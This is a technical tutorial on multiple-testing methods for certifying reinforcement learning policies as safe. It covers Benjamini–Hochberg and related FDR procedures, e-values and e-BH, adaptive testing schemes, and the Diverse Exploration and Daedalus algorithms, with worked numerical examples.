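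Because the FDR is an average, it is more reassuring to a company that tests new batches every week than to a hospital that will test only one. The user can make the proportion of false discoveries less variable by removing near-duplicates before the test. If two candidates' weighted returns have a correlation of 0.98 on the training set, testing both adds little choice, and dropping one raises the BH thresholds for the rest. Like any other screening, this has to be done on the training set.

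### A resampling check

Benjamini and Yekutieli mention a resampling procedure that estimates the dependence from the sample instead of relying on assumptions about it. It is more powerful than BH but more complex, and it controls the FDR only approximately. The check below is only meant to help a user choose between BH and a stricter method. It runs on the training trajectories so that the user makes this choice before opening the test set.

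1. Make a table with one row for each trajectory and one column for each candidate. Fill it with the values that the test will average, which may be weighted returns, truncated returns or differences from the behaviour policy.
2. Compute the correlation between every pair of columns, and note any that are clearly negative.
3. Centre every candidate at the bound. Subtract each column's average from all its entries and add ρ−, or the corresponding threshold if the columns hold differences.
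4. Draw as many rows as the test set has, at random and with replacement. Take each row whole, so that all the candidates keep their values from the same trajectory.
5. Compute a p-value for each candidate by the planned method, run BH at level δ and record how many policies it accepts.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 about 10,000 times.

In the resampled data, every candidate's true mean is exactly ρ−, so the candidates are as close to safe as unsafe policies can be. Any acceptance is false, so the fraction of repetitions in which BH accepts at least one candidate estimates both the FWER and the FDR for this case. Resampling each column separately would destroy the correlations that the resampling needs to preserve.

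With 10,000 repetitions and a true rate of 5%, the estimated fraction has a standard error of about 0.22 percentage points, so a result of 5.3% is consistent with proper control and 7% is not. If BH rarely accepts any policies but accepts 60 at once when it does, the batch contains many near-duplicates.

BH is a reasonable choice if no correlation is clearly negative and the fraction is no higher than δ, allowing for simulation error. If the fraction is well above δ, the user should first find out why by rerunning the check with each column resampled separately, which removes the dependence but keeps the shape of each candidate's returns. If the fraction stays high, this suggests that the p-values are inaccurate. BY doesn't correct that, so the user needs a more reliable test for each candidate. If the fraction drops back to δ, the cause is more likely dependence, and the user should switch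 to BY, or to Holm for a small batch. Strong negative correlations are a reason to consider these stricter methods even if the fraction looks acceptable.

That last precaution is necessary because the check covers only the case in which every candidate is unsafe. In Lei's examples, the FDR exceeds its target because the safe candidates tend to fail when the unsafe ones pass. The same happens in Dobriban's because more real effects pass and loosen BH's cutoff when the true nulls are more likely to produce extreme values. Neither can happen when every candidate is centred at ρ−, so a batch with either problem could pass the check. The user can add a second simulation in which the candidates that looked best in training keep a return above ρ− and only the rest are centred. The average false discovery proportion over the repetitions then estimates the FDR for that mix. Because the user has to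 guess the mix, several plausible ones are worth trying.

Rare events are another limitation. Dobriban found that the false discovery proportion in his model was modest for typical values of the shared factor and much larger for uncommon ones, so he sampled the whole range of that factor systematically. A log has no such factor to control, so the user can only run more repetitions. Distinguishing a true error rate of 5.2% from 5% by two standard errors takes about 48,000 repetitions. More repetitions do not help if a trajectory with a very large weight could occur but is absent from the training set. No resample will contain it, so the estimated correlations and the estimated error rate may both be wrong.

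## Tests that hold under any dependence or early stopping

BH requires p-values that are independent or positively dependent, and candidates that depart from the behaviour policy in opposite directions can violate this. An ordinary p-value also requires a sample size fixed in advance, so it is not valid if a user checks the results as data arrive and stops when they look good. E-values remove both requirements. An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 when the policy is unsafe, so a large e-value is evidence of safety.

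An unsafe policy's e-value E is nonnegative and has an expected value of at most 1, so Markov's inequality implies that E reaches 1/t with probability at most t. E is therefore 20 or more at most 5% of the time, and 1/E is a valid p-value.

### The e-BH procedure

Wang and Ramdas proposed e-BH, a version of BH for e-values, in 2022. The user sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least r/(kδ), and accepts the k candidates with the largest e-values. With r = 10 candidates and δ = 0.05, the threshold at rank k is 200/k. If the e-values are 260, 120, 70, 45, 12 and five values at or below 1, e-BH accepts the first three candidates, because 70 is above the rank-3 threshold of about 66.7 and every later e-value is below its own threshold.

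| Rank k | e-value | Threshold | Meets its threshold? | e-BH decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260 | 200 | yes | accept |
| 2 | 120 | 100 | yes | accept |
| 3 | 70 | 66.7 | yes | accept |
| 4 | 45 | 50 | no | fail |
| 5 | 12 | 40 | no | fail |
| 6 to 10 | at most 1 | 33.3 to 20 | no | fail |

The largest k is 3, so e-BH accepts three policies. Running BH on the values 1/E gives the same result. As with BH, a policy that misses the threshold at its own rank is still accepted if a later rank meets its threshold. If the fifth e-value had been 40 instead of 12, e-BH would have accepted the top five policies, including the fourth, whose e-value is 45.

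The proof is shorter than either proof for BH. Suppose e-BH accepts A policies. Every accepted policy i then has an e-value Eᵢ of at least r/(Aδ), which rearranges to

1/A ≤ δEᵢ/r.

Each false acceptance adds 1/A to the false discovery proportion, so it adds at most δEᵢ/r. An unsafe candidate that fails adds nothing, which is also at most δEᵢ/r. In every data set, therefore,

FDP ≤ (δ/r) × (sum of Eᵢ over the unsafe candidates).

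Each of the r0 e-values in the sum has expected value at most 1. Taking expected values of both sides gives

FDR ≤ δ × r0/r.

The e-BH proof works however the e-values are related, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values under any dependence. The proofs for BH had to account for how a low p-value for one candidate is related to the total number of acceptances. The e-BH proof avoids this because its inequality holds in each data set.

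### An e-value from importance-weighted returns

Let X₁, …, X_n be a candidate's importance-weighted returns on n independent test trajectories. The e-value is the product

E = (1 + λ₁(X₁ − ρ−)) × (1 + λ₂(X₂ − ρ−)) × … × (1 + λ_n(X_n − ρ−)),

where each λ is between 0 and 1/ρ−, and the user chooses it before seeing the return it multiplies. Statisticians describe this as betting. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the candidate's returns will exceed ρ− on average. The wealth grows when a return is above ρ− and shrinks when it is below, and λ sets the size of the bet.

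The product is a valid e-value if returns are nonnegative and ρ− is positive. The smallest possible X is zero, which gives a factor of 1 − λρ−, and this is not negative because λ is at most 1/ρ−. λ may depend on earlier trajectories, but the next trajectory is independent of them, so the expected value of the next factor given the earlier trajectories is 1 + λ(ρ(π) − ρ−), which is at most 1 for an unsafe policy. Multiplying by this factor can't raise the expected wealth, so the expected wealth is at most 1 after any number of trajectories.

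The argument does not assume an upper bound on X, so importance weights can be arbitrarily large, and the user needs neither a truncation threshold nor a normal approximation. If the behaviour policy never took some of the candidate's actions, the only effect is that the e-value is smaller on average.

A single trajectory can still have a large effect. The user in the earlier example who saw offer A on 20 visits had a weight of about 12,000, so with λ = 0.05 one click from that user multiplies the e-value by about 600. The error guarantee still holds because such events are rare enough under an unsafe policy. A company that doesn't want to accept a policy because of one visitor can truncate the returns at a preset cap, and the e-value remains valid.

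To test whether a policy improves on the behaviour policy, the user can bet on the differences D = R × (w − 1). If the returns R are between 0 and 1, D is at least −1, so the factor is 1 + λD with λ between 0 and 1.

### How large a bet to make

Any permitted λ gives a valid e-value, but most of them give a weak one. Suppose the advertiser has 10,000 logged trajectories and ρ− is 0.080. For one candidate, 320 trajectories have a weighted return of 2.875 and the rest have zero. The mean is 0.092 and the standard deviation is about 0.51, almost the same as in the advertiser's earlier test, and the t-test gives p = 0.009. The e-value depends on λ as follows:

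| λ | e-value |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.9 |
| 0.05 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.0000008 |

The best λ is about 0.054, although values as high as 12.5 are allowed. A small bet gains little from a good policy, while a large bet loses more on the many users who never click than it recovers from the occasional click. At the maximum λ, a single return of zero would permanently reduce the wealth to zero.

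With λ = 0.05, the p-value 1/E is 0.047. The truncated concentration inequality, which also requires no assumptions about the shape of the distribution, gave about 0.46 on nearly the same data. The bet gives much stronger evidence here only because λ was close to its best value.

A good starting point for λ is the candidate's expected gain over ρ− divided by the variance of its weighted returns, which in this example is 0.012/0.256, or about 0.047. The user can estimate both numbers from the training trajectories. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) describes methods that update λ during the test. One sets λ from the average of the results so far, and another uses an online version of Newton's method to make the logarithm of the wealth grow faster. A simpler safeguard is to compute e-values with several fixed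 λs and average them. The average is also an e-value, because its expected value is at most 1. For the four λs in the table, the average is 6.8, well below 21, but it doesn't depend on guessing the right λ.

### Lower bounds that hold at every sample size

The same bets give lower confidence bounds. The user computes the e-value for every possible value of ρ− and rules out each value for which the e-value has ever reached 1/δ. The smallest value left is a lower bound on ρ(π). With probability at least 1 − δ, these bounds are correct at all sample sizes at once, which makes them a confidence sequence.

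*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) builds confidence sequences by betting for contextual bandits, where each trajectory has one step. In its experiments, the intervals were not much wider than those of existing methods that are approximate or hold at only one sample size, but the paper has no theoretical results on their width. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, improved on these intervals and allowed the maximum weight to be unknown or infinite. In their example, a trial assigns a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5 but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. Nearly all the weights for treated patients are 5, but the largest is 1,000. An interval that depends on the largest weight would be far too wide, so theirs depends on the observed variance.

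The paper's method also works when the behaviour policy changes as it learns. The user computes each weight from the action probabilities at that time, and the expected value of X stays the same. These probabilities must be positive for every action the candidate policy might take, which excludes learning rules that pick one action with certainty. The paper lists false discovery rate control for several policies under arbitrary dependence as an extension of the method.

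For longer trajectories, each whole trajectory counts as one observation in the betting e-value, and the proof doesn't change. But the weights vary more, so the best λ is smaller and the wealth grows more slowly.

### Candidates tested in stages

So far the test data have been fixed, but a user may instead check the results after each batch of trajectories, stop if a candidate passes, and otherwise collect more. Ordinary p-values are not valid under this kind of early stopping. Suppose a candidate's return is almost exactly ρ−, and the user runs a 5% t-test after each of five equal batches, stopping as soon as it passes. The chance of a false acceptance is then about 13%. If the user can keep adding batches indefinitely, it approaches 100%, because the test statistic keeps fluctuating and eventually crosses any fixed threshold.

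Choosing which candidate to test next causes another problem. If the user gives more runs to candidates that did well early on, each candidate's sample size depends on its own results and those of the other candidates. The p-values are then not independent or based on fixed samples.

E-values built by betting remain valid under any dependence or early stopping. Given everything observed so far, an unsafe candidate's wealth is expected to stay the same or fall on the next trajectory. A stopping rule that uses only past data cannot turn this into an expected gain, so the wealth when testing stops is an e-value. A sequence with this property is called an e-process, and e-BH can use its current values at any time.

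By Ville's inequality, an unsafe candidate's wealth has probability at most t of ever reaching 1/t. The user can therefore report 1 divided by the highest wealth so far as a p-value that is valid at any stopping time. For e-BH, the user needs the current wealth instead, because the highest wealth is not an e-value. If a candidate's wealth reached 260 and has since fallen to 30, its e-value is 30.

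An e-value must be computed on data that played no part in the decision to start it. If the user notices that candidate 7 looks promising in a batch of logs and then starts its e-value on that same batch, the result is as invalid as a p-value computed on training data.

Choosing which candidate to test next matters mainly in live trials. Each new trajectory in a log updates the e-values of all the candidates at once, whereas each live run tests only one policy and may cost money or put someone at risk. Returns from live runs need no importance weights. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical practice, in which engineers train candidates on old data, evaluate them from logs or in live runs, and deploy the one with the highest estimated value. Without a separate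 test, this practice does not limit how often the deployed policy is below ρ−.

### A bandit method that keeps BH

*A Bandit Approach to Multiple Testing with False Discovery Control* (Jamieson and Jain, 2018) combines BH with methods for multi-armed bandits, problems in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. In policy testing, each option is a candidate policy, and its reward is the return of one live run, scaled to between 0 and 1.

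The method first runs each candidate once. It then keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's return that is valid at all sample sizes. At each step, it runs the candidate with the highest upper limit among those not yet accepted. A candidate has a high upper limit if its average is high or if it has had few runs, so the method favours promising candidates but can still return to those that started badly. After each run, it applies BH to the lower limits and accepts the candidates that pass, and the user can stop at any time.

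To prove that this controls the false discovery rate at δ, Jamieson and Jain run BH at the lower level δ/(6.4 ln(36/δ)). At δ = 0.05 this is about 0.0012, or 1/42 of the original level, regardless of the number of candidates. The BY correction is also valid for these p-values. Its divisor grows with the number of candidates, but is only 2.93 for ten candidates and 14.4 for a million, so a user who wants a proven guarantee will do better with BY. Jamieson and Jain believe the need for a lower level is partly an artefact of their proofs, and they recommend running BH at δ itself.

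Their simulations followed this recommendation, so the results are for a version whose error rate they have not proved to be controlled. The rewards were normal with variance 1, and the method had to find 95% of the options that were better than the baseline. In every setting they report, it needed at most about a third as many samples as equal allocation, whether that allocation covered all the options or only those not yet accepted.

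The adaptive method saves samples even if all the safe candidates have the same return, because it can stop running a candidate once it has accepted it. In that case, equal allocation needs more samples by a factor of roughly ln(r/m), ignoring constants, where m is the number of safe candidates. Optimizely, a company that runs online experiments, put an algorithm based on this work into production.

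The user cannot confirm with any method that nearly all the safe policies have been found, because no practical number of runs is enough to distinguish a candidate just above ρ− from one just below it. The user therefore has to base the decision to stop on whether the budget is spent or enough policies have been accepted.

### Adaptive learn-then-test

Zecchin, Park and Simeone (2024), in *Adaptive Learn-then-Test*, use e-values instead. Their starting point is learn-then-test (LTT), a procedure for choosing a system's settings, or hyperparameters, by testing each one on a fixed data set with p-values. The adaptive version (aLTT) tests in rounds. With each candidate policy as a setting, a round has five steps:

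1. Choose one or more candidates, using the results of earlier rounds if desired.
2. Run each chosen candidate and record its return, scaled to between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply its e-value by 1 + λ(X − ρ−), where X is the return. Leave the e-values of the other candidates unchanged.
4. Run e-BH on all the current e-values. A user who wants to control the FWER can instead apply Bonferroni or Holm to the p-values based on the highest wealth so far.
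5. Stop if the number of accepted policies has reached a preset target or the budget is spent. Otherwise, start another round.

The paper states the bet in terms of a loss and a maximum acceptable average loss. If the loss is 1 − X and the maximum is 1 − ρ−, the formula and the range of λ are the same as for the betting e-value above.

For step 1, Zecchin and colleagues use a rule called ε-greedy. With probability 1 − ε it picks the candidate with the largest e-value among those not yet accepted, and with probability ε it picks one at random. The choice of rule affects how soon the method finds safe policies but not the guarantee, so the user can try aggressive rules.

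The paper's definition of the false discovery rate needs a correction. It averages the unsafe share only over cases where at least one policy passes, and Benjamini and Hochberg showed that no useful procedure can always control that quantity. The e-BH procedure instead limits the ordinary false discovery rate, and Farzaneh and Simeone state the theorem for that rate.

One of the paper's two applications is choosing among policies from offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies on a fixed data set without live interaction. Estimates of their performance from old data can differ substantially from their real performance, so the experiment tested the policies in live interaction, using each policy's average reward per step as its return. Zecchin and colleagues compared LTT with aLTT at an error level of 10%, choosing candidates either without regard to earlier results or with ε set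 to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.95. They measured the share of safe policies that each method found over several thousand rounds, and they report that aLTT performed as well as LTT in a fraction of the rounds.

Farzaneh and Simeone tested 20 versions of a learning-based scheduler, which decides when a wireless network sends data packets. Each version weighted its goals differently. A version counted as safe if its average delay for the most urgent packets was at most 10 milliseconds. In each round, they ran one version in a simulator. They fixed λ at 1.5 out of a possible 2, set the error level at 10% and allowed up to 2,000 rounds. They repeated the experiment 200 times.

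With ε = 0.25 and e-BH, the method took about 150 rounds to find half as many safe versions as random choice found in all 2,000. With Bonferroni instead of e-BH, it took about 335. The lower ε was, the faster the method found safe versions and the larger the share it had found by the end. Accepting one version on its own requires an e-value of at least 200, and a run with no delay multiplies the e-value by only 1.75, so even a perfect scheduler needs ten runs. Random choice spreads its runs over all 20 versions, most of which may be far from this threshold.

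### Running the most promising candidate is not always best

A greedy rule can spend too long on a candidate that had a lucky start. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection*, propose ranking candidates by growth per run instead of total wealth. Their method divides the logarithm of each candidate's e-value by its number of runs, adds random noise that is larger for candidates with fewer runs, and then runs the not-yet-accepted candidate with the highest result.

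Suppose candidate A has an e-value of 50 after 500 runs and candidate B has an e-value of 5 after 20 runs. A greedy rule runs A next. The natural log of the e-value has grown by an average of 0.008 per run for A and 0.080 for B, so the new method will usually run B, which is likely to reach its threshold sooner.

They also prove that e-BH never withdraws an acceptance if the user stops running accepted candidates. Once e-BH has accepted k policies, their e-values no longer change, so at least k e-values still meet the threshold at rank k and e-BH accepts those policies again. On a log, each new trajectory updates every candidate, so e-BH can withdraw an acceptance. If the third e-value in the first example fell from 70 to 60, e-BH would accept only two policies. The user can prevent this and keep the guarantee by deciding in advance to freeze each candidate's e-value when it passes. The later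 returns are still worth watching because they may show that accepting a policy was a mistake.

The paper gives an upper bound on the number of runs the method needs to find every safe candidate, and a lower bound for any method with the same error control. For normally distributed returns, the two bounds agree up to logarithmic factors. Earlier work had combined e-values with adaptive choice but left open how many runs this would take.

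In simulations with 50 hypotheses, each with a 10% chance of being a real effect, the new method found more real effects than random choice in every setting, and generally more than the greedy rule. It also did better than both at finding which of 140 jokes had a negative average rating. In a third experiment, the task was to detect which of 500 streams of text carried a hidden watermark from a language model. The greedy rule led at first because it quickly found the obvious cases, but the new method later overtook it. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning policies, but they suggest that a company that needs one or two safe policies soon may prefer the greedy rule, while one that wants as many as possible may prefer the new method.

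### What e-BH costs on fixed data

On a fixed data set with accurate p-values, e-BH usually accepts fewer candidates than BH. An e-value of E converts to a p-value of 1/E at best, which is usually larger than the p-value from a t-test. If the estimated return is T standard errors above ρ− and the returns are not too skewed, the best possible λ gives an e-value of about exp(T²/2). The following calculation applies this formula to the five candidates that BH accepted from the advertiser's batch of ten.

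| Rank k | p-value | 1/p | e-value with the best λ | e-BH threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 118 | 200 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 250 | 34 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 63 | 10 | 66.7 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 56 | 9 | 50 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 42 | 7 | 40 |

No e-value reaches its threshold, so e-BH accepts none of the five, even with the best λ for each candidate. Holm accepted two and BY accepted one, and both methods are also valid under any dependence. If the advertiser collected about 90% more trajectories and the estimates stayed the same, e-BH would accept all five.

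The e-value's disadvantage is smaller for candidates with strong evidence. For a policy like the one in the betting example to pass on its own among ten, the t-test typically needs about 12,000 trajectories and the e-value about 17,000. A user who monitors the e-value can also stop as soon as the policy passes, while a fixed-sample test requires the full planned sample even if the policy is much better than expected.

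The published experiments don't directly measure the loss from replacing BH with e-BH, because Lin and colleagues used e-BH with all three of their sampling rules. Their results instead show the benefit of choosing runs well.

Part of the loss comes from the betting e-value, not from e-BH itself. Wang shows that BY is a special case of e-BH. For ten candidates at δ = 0.05, BY uses the corrected level 0.0171 and divides the range from zero to that level into ten equal bands. If a p-value in the j-th band gets an e-value of 200/j, and one above 0.0171 gets zero, the e-values are valid and e-BH makes exactly the same decisions as BY. In the advertiser's batch, the smallest p-value gets an e-value of 200 and passes, and the second gets 66.7 and fails. A user with accurate p-values and a fixed log therefore has no reason to replace those p-values with betting e-values. Betting e-values are more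 useful when the weights are too large for a t-test to be reliable, or when the user wants to stop early.

Other improvements use the gaps between the thresholds. With ten candidates, e-BH treats an e-value of 190 the same as one of 100, and one of 19 the same as zero. Rounding every e-value down to the nearest threshold therefore doesn't change the decisions, but it lowers the expected value under an unsafe policy below 1. The user can then boost the e-values, which means multiplying them by a constant greater than 1, as long as the expected value after rounding is still at most 1. Lin and colleagues suggest combining their sampling method with boosted versions of e-BH, one of which uses conditional calibration, the idea behind the dependence-adjusted BH procedure. To find the constant, the user must know how the e-value is distributed for an unsafe policy. This can be worked out for a live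 trial with yes-or-no outcomes, but generally not for a log with large and irregular importance weights.

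## Repeated rounds of testing: the Diverse Exploration algorithm

A learning system that improves a live website usually tests policies in repeated rounds. In each round, it deploys the policies that pass, collects new trajectories from them and learns new candidates for the next round. In *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, Cohen, Yu and Wright use BH in such a loop. Their algorithm deploys every policy that passes, not only the best one, so it has to test several candidates in each round. They want the expected return to rise within a few rounds, while every deployed policy reaches ρ− with probability at least 1 − δ per round.

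### One round, step by step

The user chooses a starting policy, the number of candidates r, the number of trajectories n to collect per round, and the level δ. The training set and the test set both start empty. Each round then has five steps:

1. Deploy all the currently accepted policies equally. If there are m of them, each produces n/m trajectories. Record which policy produced each trajectory. In the first round, the starting policy runs alone.
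2. Add a fifth of each policy's trajectories to the training set and the rest to the test set.
3. Learn r candidates from the training set. Train one candidate on the whole set and each of the others on a bootstrap sample of it.
4. Set ρ− to a lower confidence bound on the average return in the test set, which is an estimate with its own error.
5. Compute each candidate's t-test from its importance-weighted returns on the test set, and run BH at level δ. If any candidates pass, they replace the deployed policies. If none pass, the old policies stay.

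The bootstrap samples give each candidate slightly different training data, so the candidates learn different behaviour. The algorithm samples each round's trajectories separately, because sampling from the whole training set at once could leave out some rounds almost entirely. Training on a sample can produce worse policies when data are scarce, so the algorithm trains one candidate on the full set.

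The algorithm never empties either set, so with 40 trajectories per round, the first test uses 32 trajectories and the sixteenth uses 512. Since ρ− comes from all the test trajectories so far, it rises as the policies improve but lags behind the current policies' return, so a candidate can be somewhat worse than the policies it replaces and still count as safe.

### Why several behaviour policies help

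Importance-weighted returns vary much more for candidates that differ from the behaviour policy than for those that resemble it. When a site deploys only one policy, candidates similar to it get precise estimates and pass easily, while equally good but different candidates tend to fail, so the next policy tends to resemble the last one.

In a simple example, each trajectory has one step and users click half the time, whichever offer they see. The site can run a policy that shows offer A 80% of the time, a policy that shows offer B 80% of the time, or both policies equally. One candidate shows A 90% of the time and the other shows B 90% of the time. The table gives the variance of a single weighted return.

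| Candidate | Logs from the mostly-A policy | Logs from the mostly-B policy | Half from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% A | 0.28 | 1.78 | 1.03 |
| 90% B | 1.78 | 0.28 | 1.03 |

When each policy supplies half the logs, a candidate's variance is the average of its variances under the two policies. The average over both candidates is 1.03 in every column, so equal deployment evens out the variances without lowering their average. Cohen, Yu and Wright prove more generally that the average variance across candidates under equal deployment equals the expected average from running just one of the deployed policies, picked at random.

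They also prove that, of all allocations, equal deployment has the smallest worst-case distance from the ideal one, which is the split of the n trajectories that would make the variances most alike. The user cannot compute this ideal while the next candidates are still unknown. The distance is measured in numbers of trajectories, and an allocation closer to the ideal does not always make the variances more alike.

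A shorter argument uses the variances directly. A candidate's gap is the difference between its variance and the average variance across candidates. When the policies are deployed equally, each candidate's gap is the average of its gaps under each policy alone. Positive and negative gaps partly cancel in that average, so the gaps are on average no larger than if one randomly picked policy were deployed alone.

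Making the variances more equal can reduce the average number of accepted policies. Suppose ρ− is 0.45 in the example, so both candidates are safe, and the test set has 1,000 trajectories. With logs from the mostly-A policy, a single 5% t-test accepts the 90% A candidate 91% of the time and the 90% B candidate 32% of the time. With half the logs from each policy, it accepts each candidate 47% of the time. The average number accepted falls from 1.23 to 0.93, even though the 90% B candidate is accepted more often.

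The user can recover this loss by changing the weights. The algorithm divides by the probability of the logged actions under the policy that produced the trajectory. Dividing by the average of this probability over all the deployed policies also gives an unbiased estimate, and it avoids the large weights that result when a policy takes an action it rarely chooses. In the example, each candidate then passes about 68% of the time, so an average of 1.36 candidates pass.

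### The experiments

Cohen, Yu and Wright compared their algorithm with a baseline that differs only in setting r to 1, so it learns one candidate per round, tests it with an ordinary t-test and deploys it alone if it passes. They set δ to 0.05 and ran both on three simulated problems.

The grid world is a 4 × 4 board on which the system has to move from the bottom left corner to the top right in as few steps as possible. It can move up, down, left, right or diagonally towards the goal. There are 64 optimal policies, and many good policies choose different moves in most squares. The other problems were mountain car and Acrobot, in which a motor has to swing up a two-part arm.

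In the grid world, each round collected 40 trajectories, and the results are averages over 50 runs. From the seventh round on, Diverse Exploration had the higher average return, and it ended at 0.73 compared with 0.65 for the baseline. It first confirmed an optimal policy after 16 rounds on average, and the baseline after 22, a difference of 240 trajectories. Diverse Exploration confirmed an optimal policy in all 50 runs, and the baseline in 45. The paper does not explain how the baseline's average of 22 rounds accounts for the other five runs.

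For all three problems, the paper reports an aggregate return, which corresponds to the area under the learning curve. A higher value means the policies improved sooner or further.

| Problem | Baseline | Diverse Exploration | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 604.970 | 675.562 | 11.7% |
| Mountain car | 362.038 | 381.333 | 5.3% |
| Acrobot | 417.145 | 430.146 | 3.1% |

The smaller gains on mountain car and Acrobot may partly reflect how the candidates were made. The algorithm mixes each candidate with an earlier behaviour policy, which also makes the candidates' test results more alike. The earlier policy had a weight of 0.3 in the grid world and 0.9 in the other two problems, so the candidates in those two could differ much less. With lower weights, Diverse Exploration still beat the baseline but needed many more rounds.

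These experiments support deploying several policies, at least in small simulated problems with many good solutions, but they provide little evidence about BH. The paper does not report r, the number of candidates tested per round, so readers cannot tell how strict the thresholds were. The baseline learns one candidate, deploys one policy and needs no correction, so comparing against it does not isolate the effect of BH. That would require testing the same r candidates with BH, with Holm's method and with no correction, and comparing both the returns and the errors.

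On safety, Cohen, Yu and Wright report only that the error rate was well below 5% in all experiments. They define this rate as the probability that the algorithm wrongly declared a policy safe. If the rate is per tested candidate, the share of deployed policies that were unsafe could still have been much higher.

### What BH guarantees within a round

The stated goal is that a deployed policy is safe with probability at least 1 − δ in each round. If this means that all the deployed policies are simultaneously safe with that probability, the user needs a method that controls the FWER, such as Holm's, because BH does not.

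BH achieves the goal if the goal applies to a randomly chosen trajectory. Suppose eight policies pass and one of them is unsafe. Each runs an eighth of the next round's trajectories, so the unsafe one runs 12.5% of them, which is also the false discovery proportion. The two percentages match in every round because the accepted policies run equal numbers of trajectories, apart from rounding when n is not divisible by the number of policies. The false discovery rate is therefore the expected share of the next round's trajectories run by newly accepted unsafe policies. If BH keeps this rate at or below 5%, a visitor in that round has at most a 5% chance of meeting a newly accepted unsafe policy.

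This depends on the site giving each deployed policy equal traffic. If it gave most of its traffic to the policy with the highest estimated return, the expected share of traffic handled by unsafe policies could be above or below the false discovery rate.

The limit also covers only newly accepted policies. When no candidate passes, the site runs the old set for another round, including any unsafe policies in it. Suppose ρ− is fixed and every candidate in every round is just below it. With independent tests on new data, BH accepts at least one candidate in 5% of rounds. After the first acceptance, the site always runs an unsafe policy, because any later replacement is also unsafe. The chance that the site is running an unsafe policy after 20 rounds is 64%, even though each round's false discovery rate is 5%.

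### Reusing the test data

The t-test assumes that a candidate does not depend on the trajectories used to test it. This is true in the first round, when the algorithm learns all the candidates from the training set. But the first round's test results determine which policies the site deploys next, and those policies produce new training trajectories, from which the algorithm learns the second round's candidates. It tests these candidates on a test set that still contains the first round's trajectories. The first round's test trajectories have therefore influenced the candidates they are now used to test.

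Thomas and colleagues described this problem in 2015 for two algorithms that test one candidate per round. The first, Daedalus, keeps a list of accepted policies and always runs the one it predicts will perform best. It splits the new trajectories as Diverse Exploration does. If the new candidate passes and its predicted return is higher than that of every policy on the list, Daedalus adds it to the list and empties the test set. It therefore tests later candidates only on trajectories collected after that acceptance.

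Daedalus2 works the same way but keeps the old test trajectories. It also uses them, together with the training set, to predict which accepted policy is best. With 100 trajectories per round, the test set grows from 80 trajectories after one round to 800 after ten, which cuts the standard error by more than two thirds. In Daedalus, the test set starts again from 80 after each acceptance.

The theoretical guarantee covers Daedalus, but Thomas and colleagues recommend Daedalus2. They argue that old test data can influence a new candidate only slightly, and that their conservative concentration inequality more than compensates for this influence. The problem does not arise before Daedalus2 accepts its first policy, because the initial policy produces all the data until then, regardless of the test results.

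They ran only Daedalus2. It made no errors in the grid world or the advertising problem, though the advertising result comes from only ten runs. On mountain car, its error rate was below 0.6% with all three types of lower bound. In all these experiments, ρ− stayed at the estimated return of the initial policy, so later candidates could have returns well above it and would have been safe even if the test had been too lenient. Diverse Exploration raises ρ− as its policies improve, which leaves candidates closer to the bound, so the low error rates of Daedalus2 may not carry over to it.

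Reusing trajectories could make an unsafe candidate much more likely to pass. Suppose an unsafe candidate right at the bound passes a 5% test in the first round by luck, and the second round's candidate is nearly identical. If the second test uses equal numbers of trajectories from both rounds, the second candidate passes about 40% of the time, because half of its test data are the trajectories that made the first look good. With only new trajectories, it would pass 5% of the time.

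The average effect is much smaller, because an unsafe policy passes by luck in only 5% of first rounds. If the second candidate is otherwise unrelated to the first, the overall chance of falsely accepting it rises from 5% to about 7%. This agrees with Thomas and colleagues' view that the effect is small. But the errors are concentrated in cases where an unsafe policy is already running, and mixing new candidates with an accepted policy makes near-copies more common.

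A user who wants the full guarantee can start a new test set after each acceptance, as Daedalus does. The old test trajectories can then go into the training set, where they help produce better candidates without affecting the next test. This is easier for a company with millions of visitors than for one that collects 40 trajectories per round.

Other researchers have looked for ways to reuse one data set. Javanmard and Montanari (2015), in *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate*, describe a public database in which researchers must add samples for each new test. The database manager sets the number of samples to control the FWER and preserve the tests' power. They also mention work that answers a series of questions, each chosen in response to earlier answers, using ideas from differential privacy, a set of methods for limiting what a published result reveals about individual records.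 The database scheme assumes that all samples come from the same distribution, but successive policies produce trajectories from different distributions.

### How errors add up over many rounds

If each round has a 5% limit on the probability of accepting an unsafe policy, the probability of accepting at least one over all rounds can exceed 5%, even with a new test set for every round. Thomas and colleagues originally stated that Daedalus accepts at least one unsafe policy over k rounds with probability at most min(1, 2δ). Thomas (2017) corrected this to min(1, kδ) in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. Like Bonferroni's, this limit holds however the rounds depend on each other.

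At δ = 0.05, the limit kδ reaches 1 after 20 rounds and is no longer informative. The baseline in the grid world needed 22 rounds on average to confirm an optimal policy. If the rounds were independent, the limit would be 1 − (1 − δ)^k, or 68% for 22 rounds. Thomas leaves open whether this smaller limit applies to Daedalus, because its rounds share training data.

The false discovery rate can also grow when a user combines rounds. In the example where every candidate is just below ρ−, the chance that at least one passes in 20 rounds is 64%, and every policy that passes is unsafe. The combined false discovery rate is therefore 64%, because rounds without acceptances no longer enter the average as separate zeros.

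The combined rate over k rounds is at most kδ. If F of the A policies accepted in one round are unsafe, that round adds F divided by the total number of acceptances to the combined proportion. The total is at least A, so the round adds at most F/A, which BH keeps at or below δ on average.

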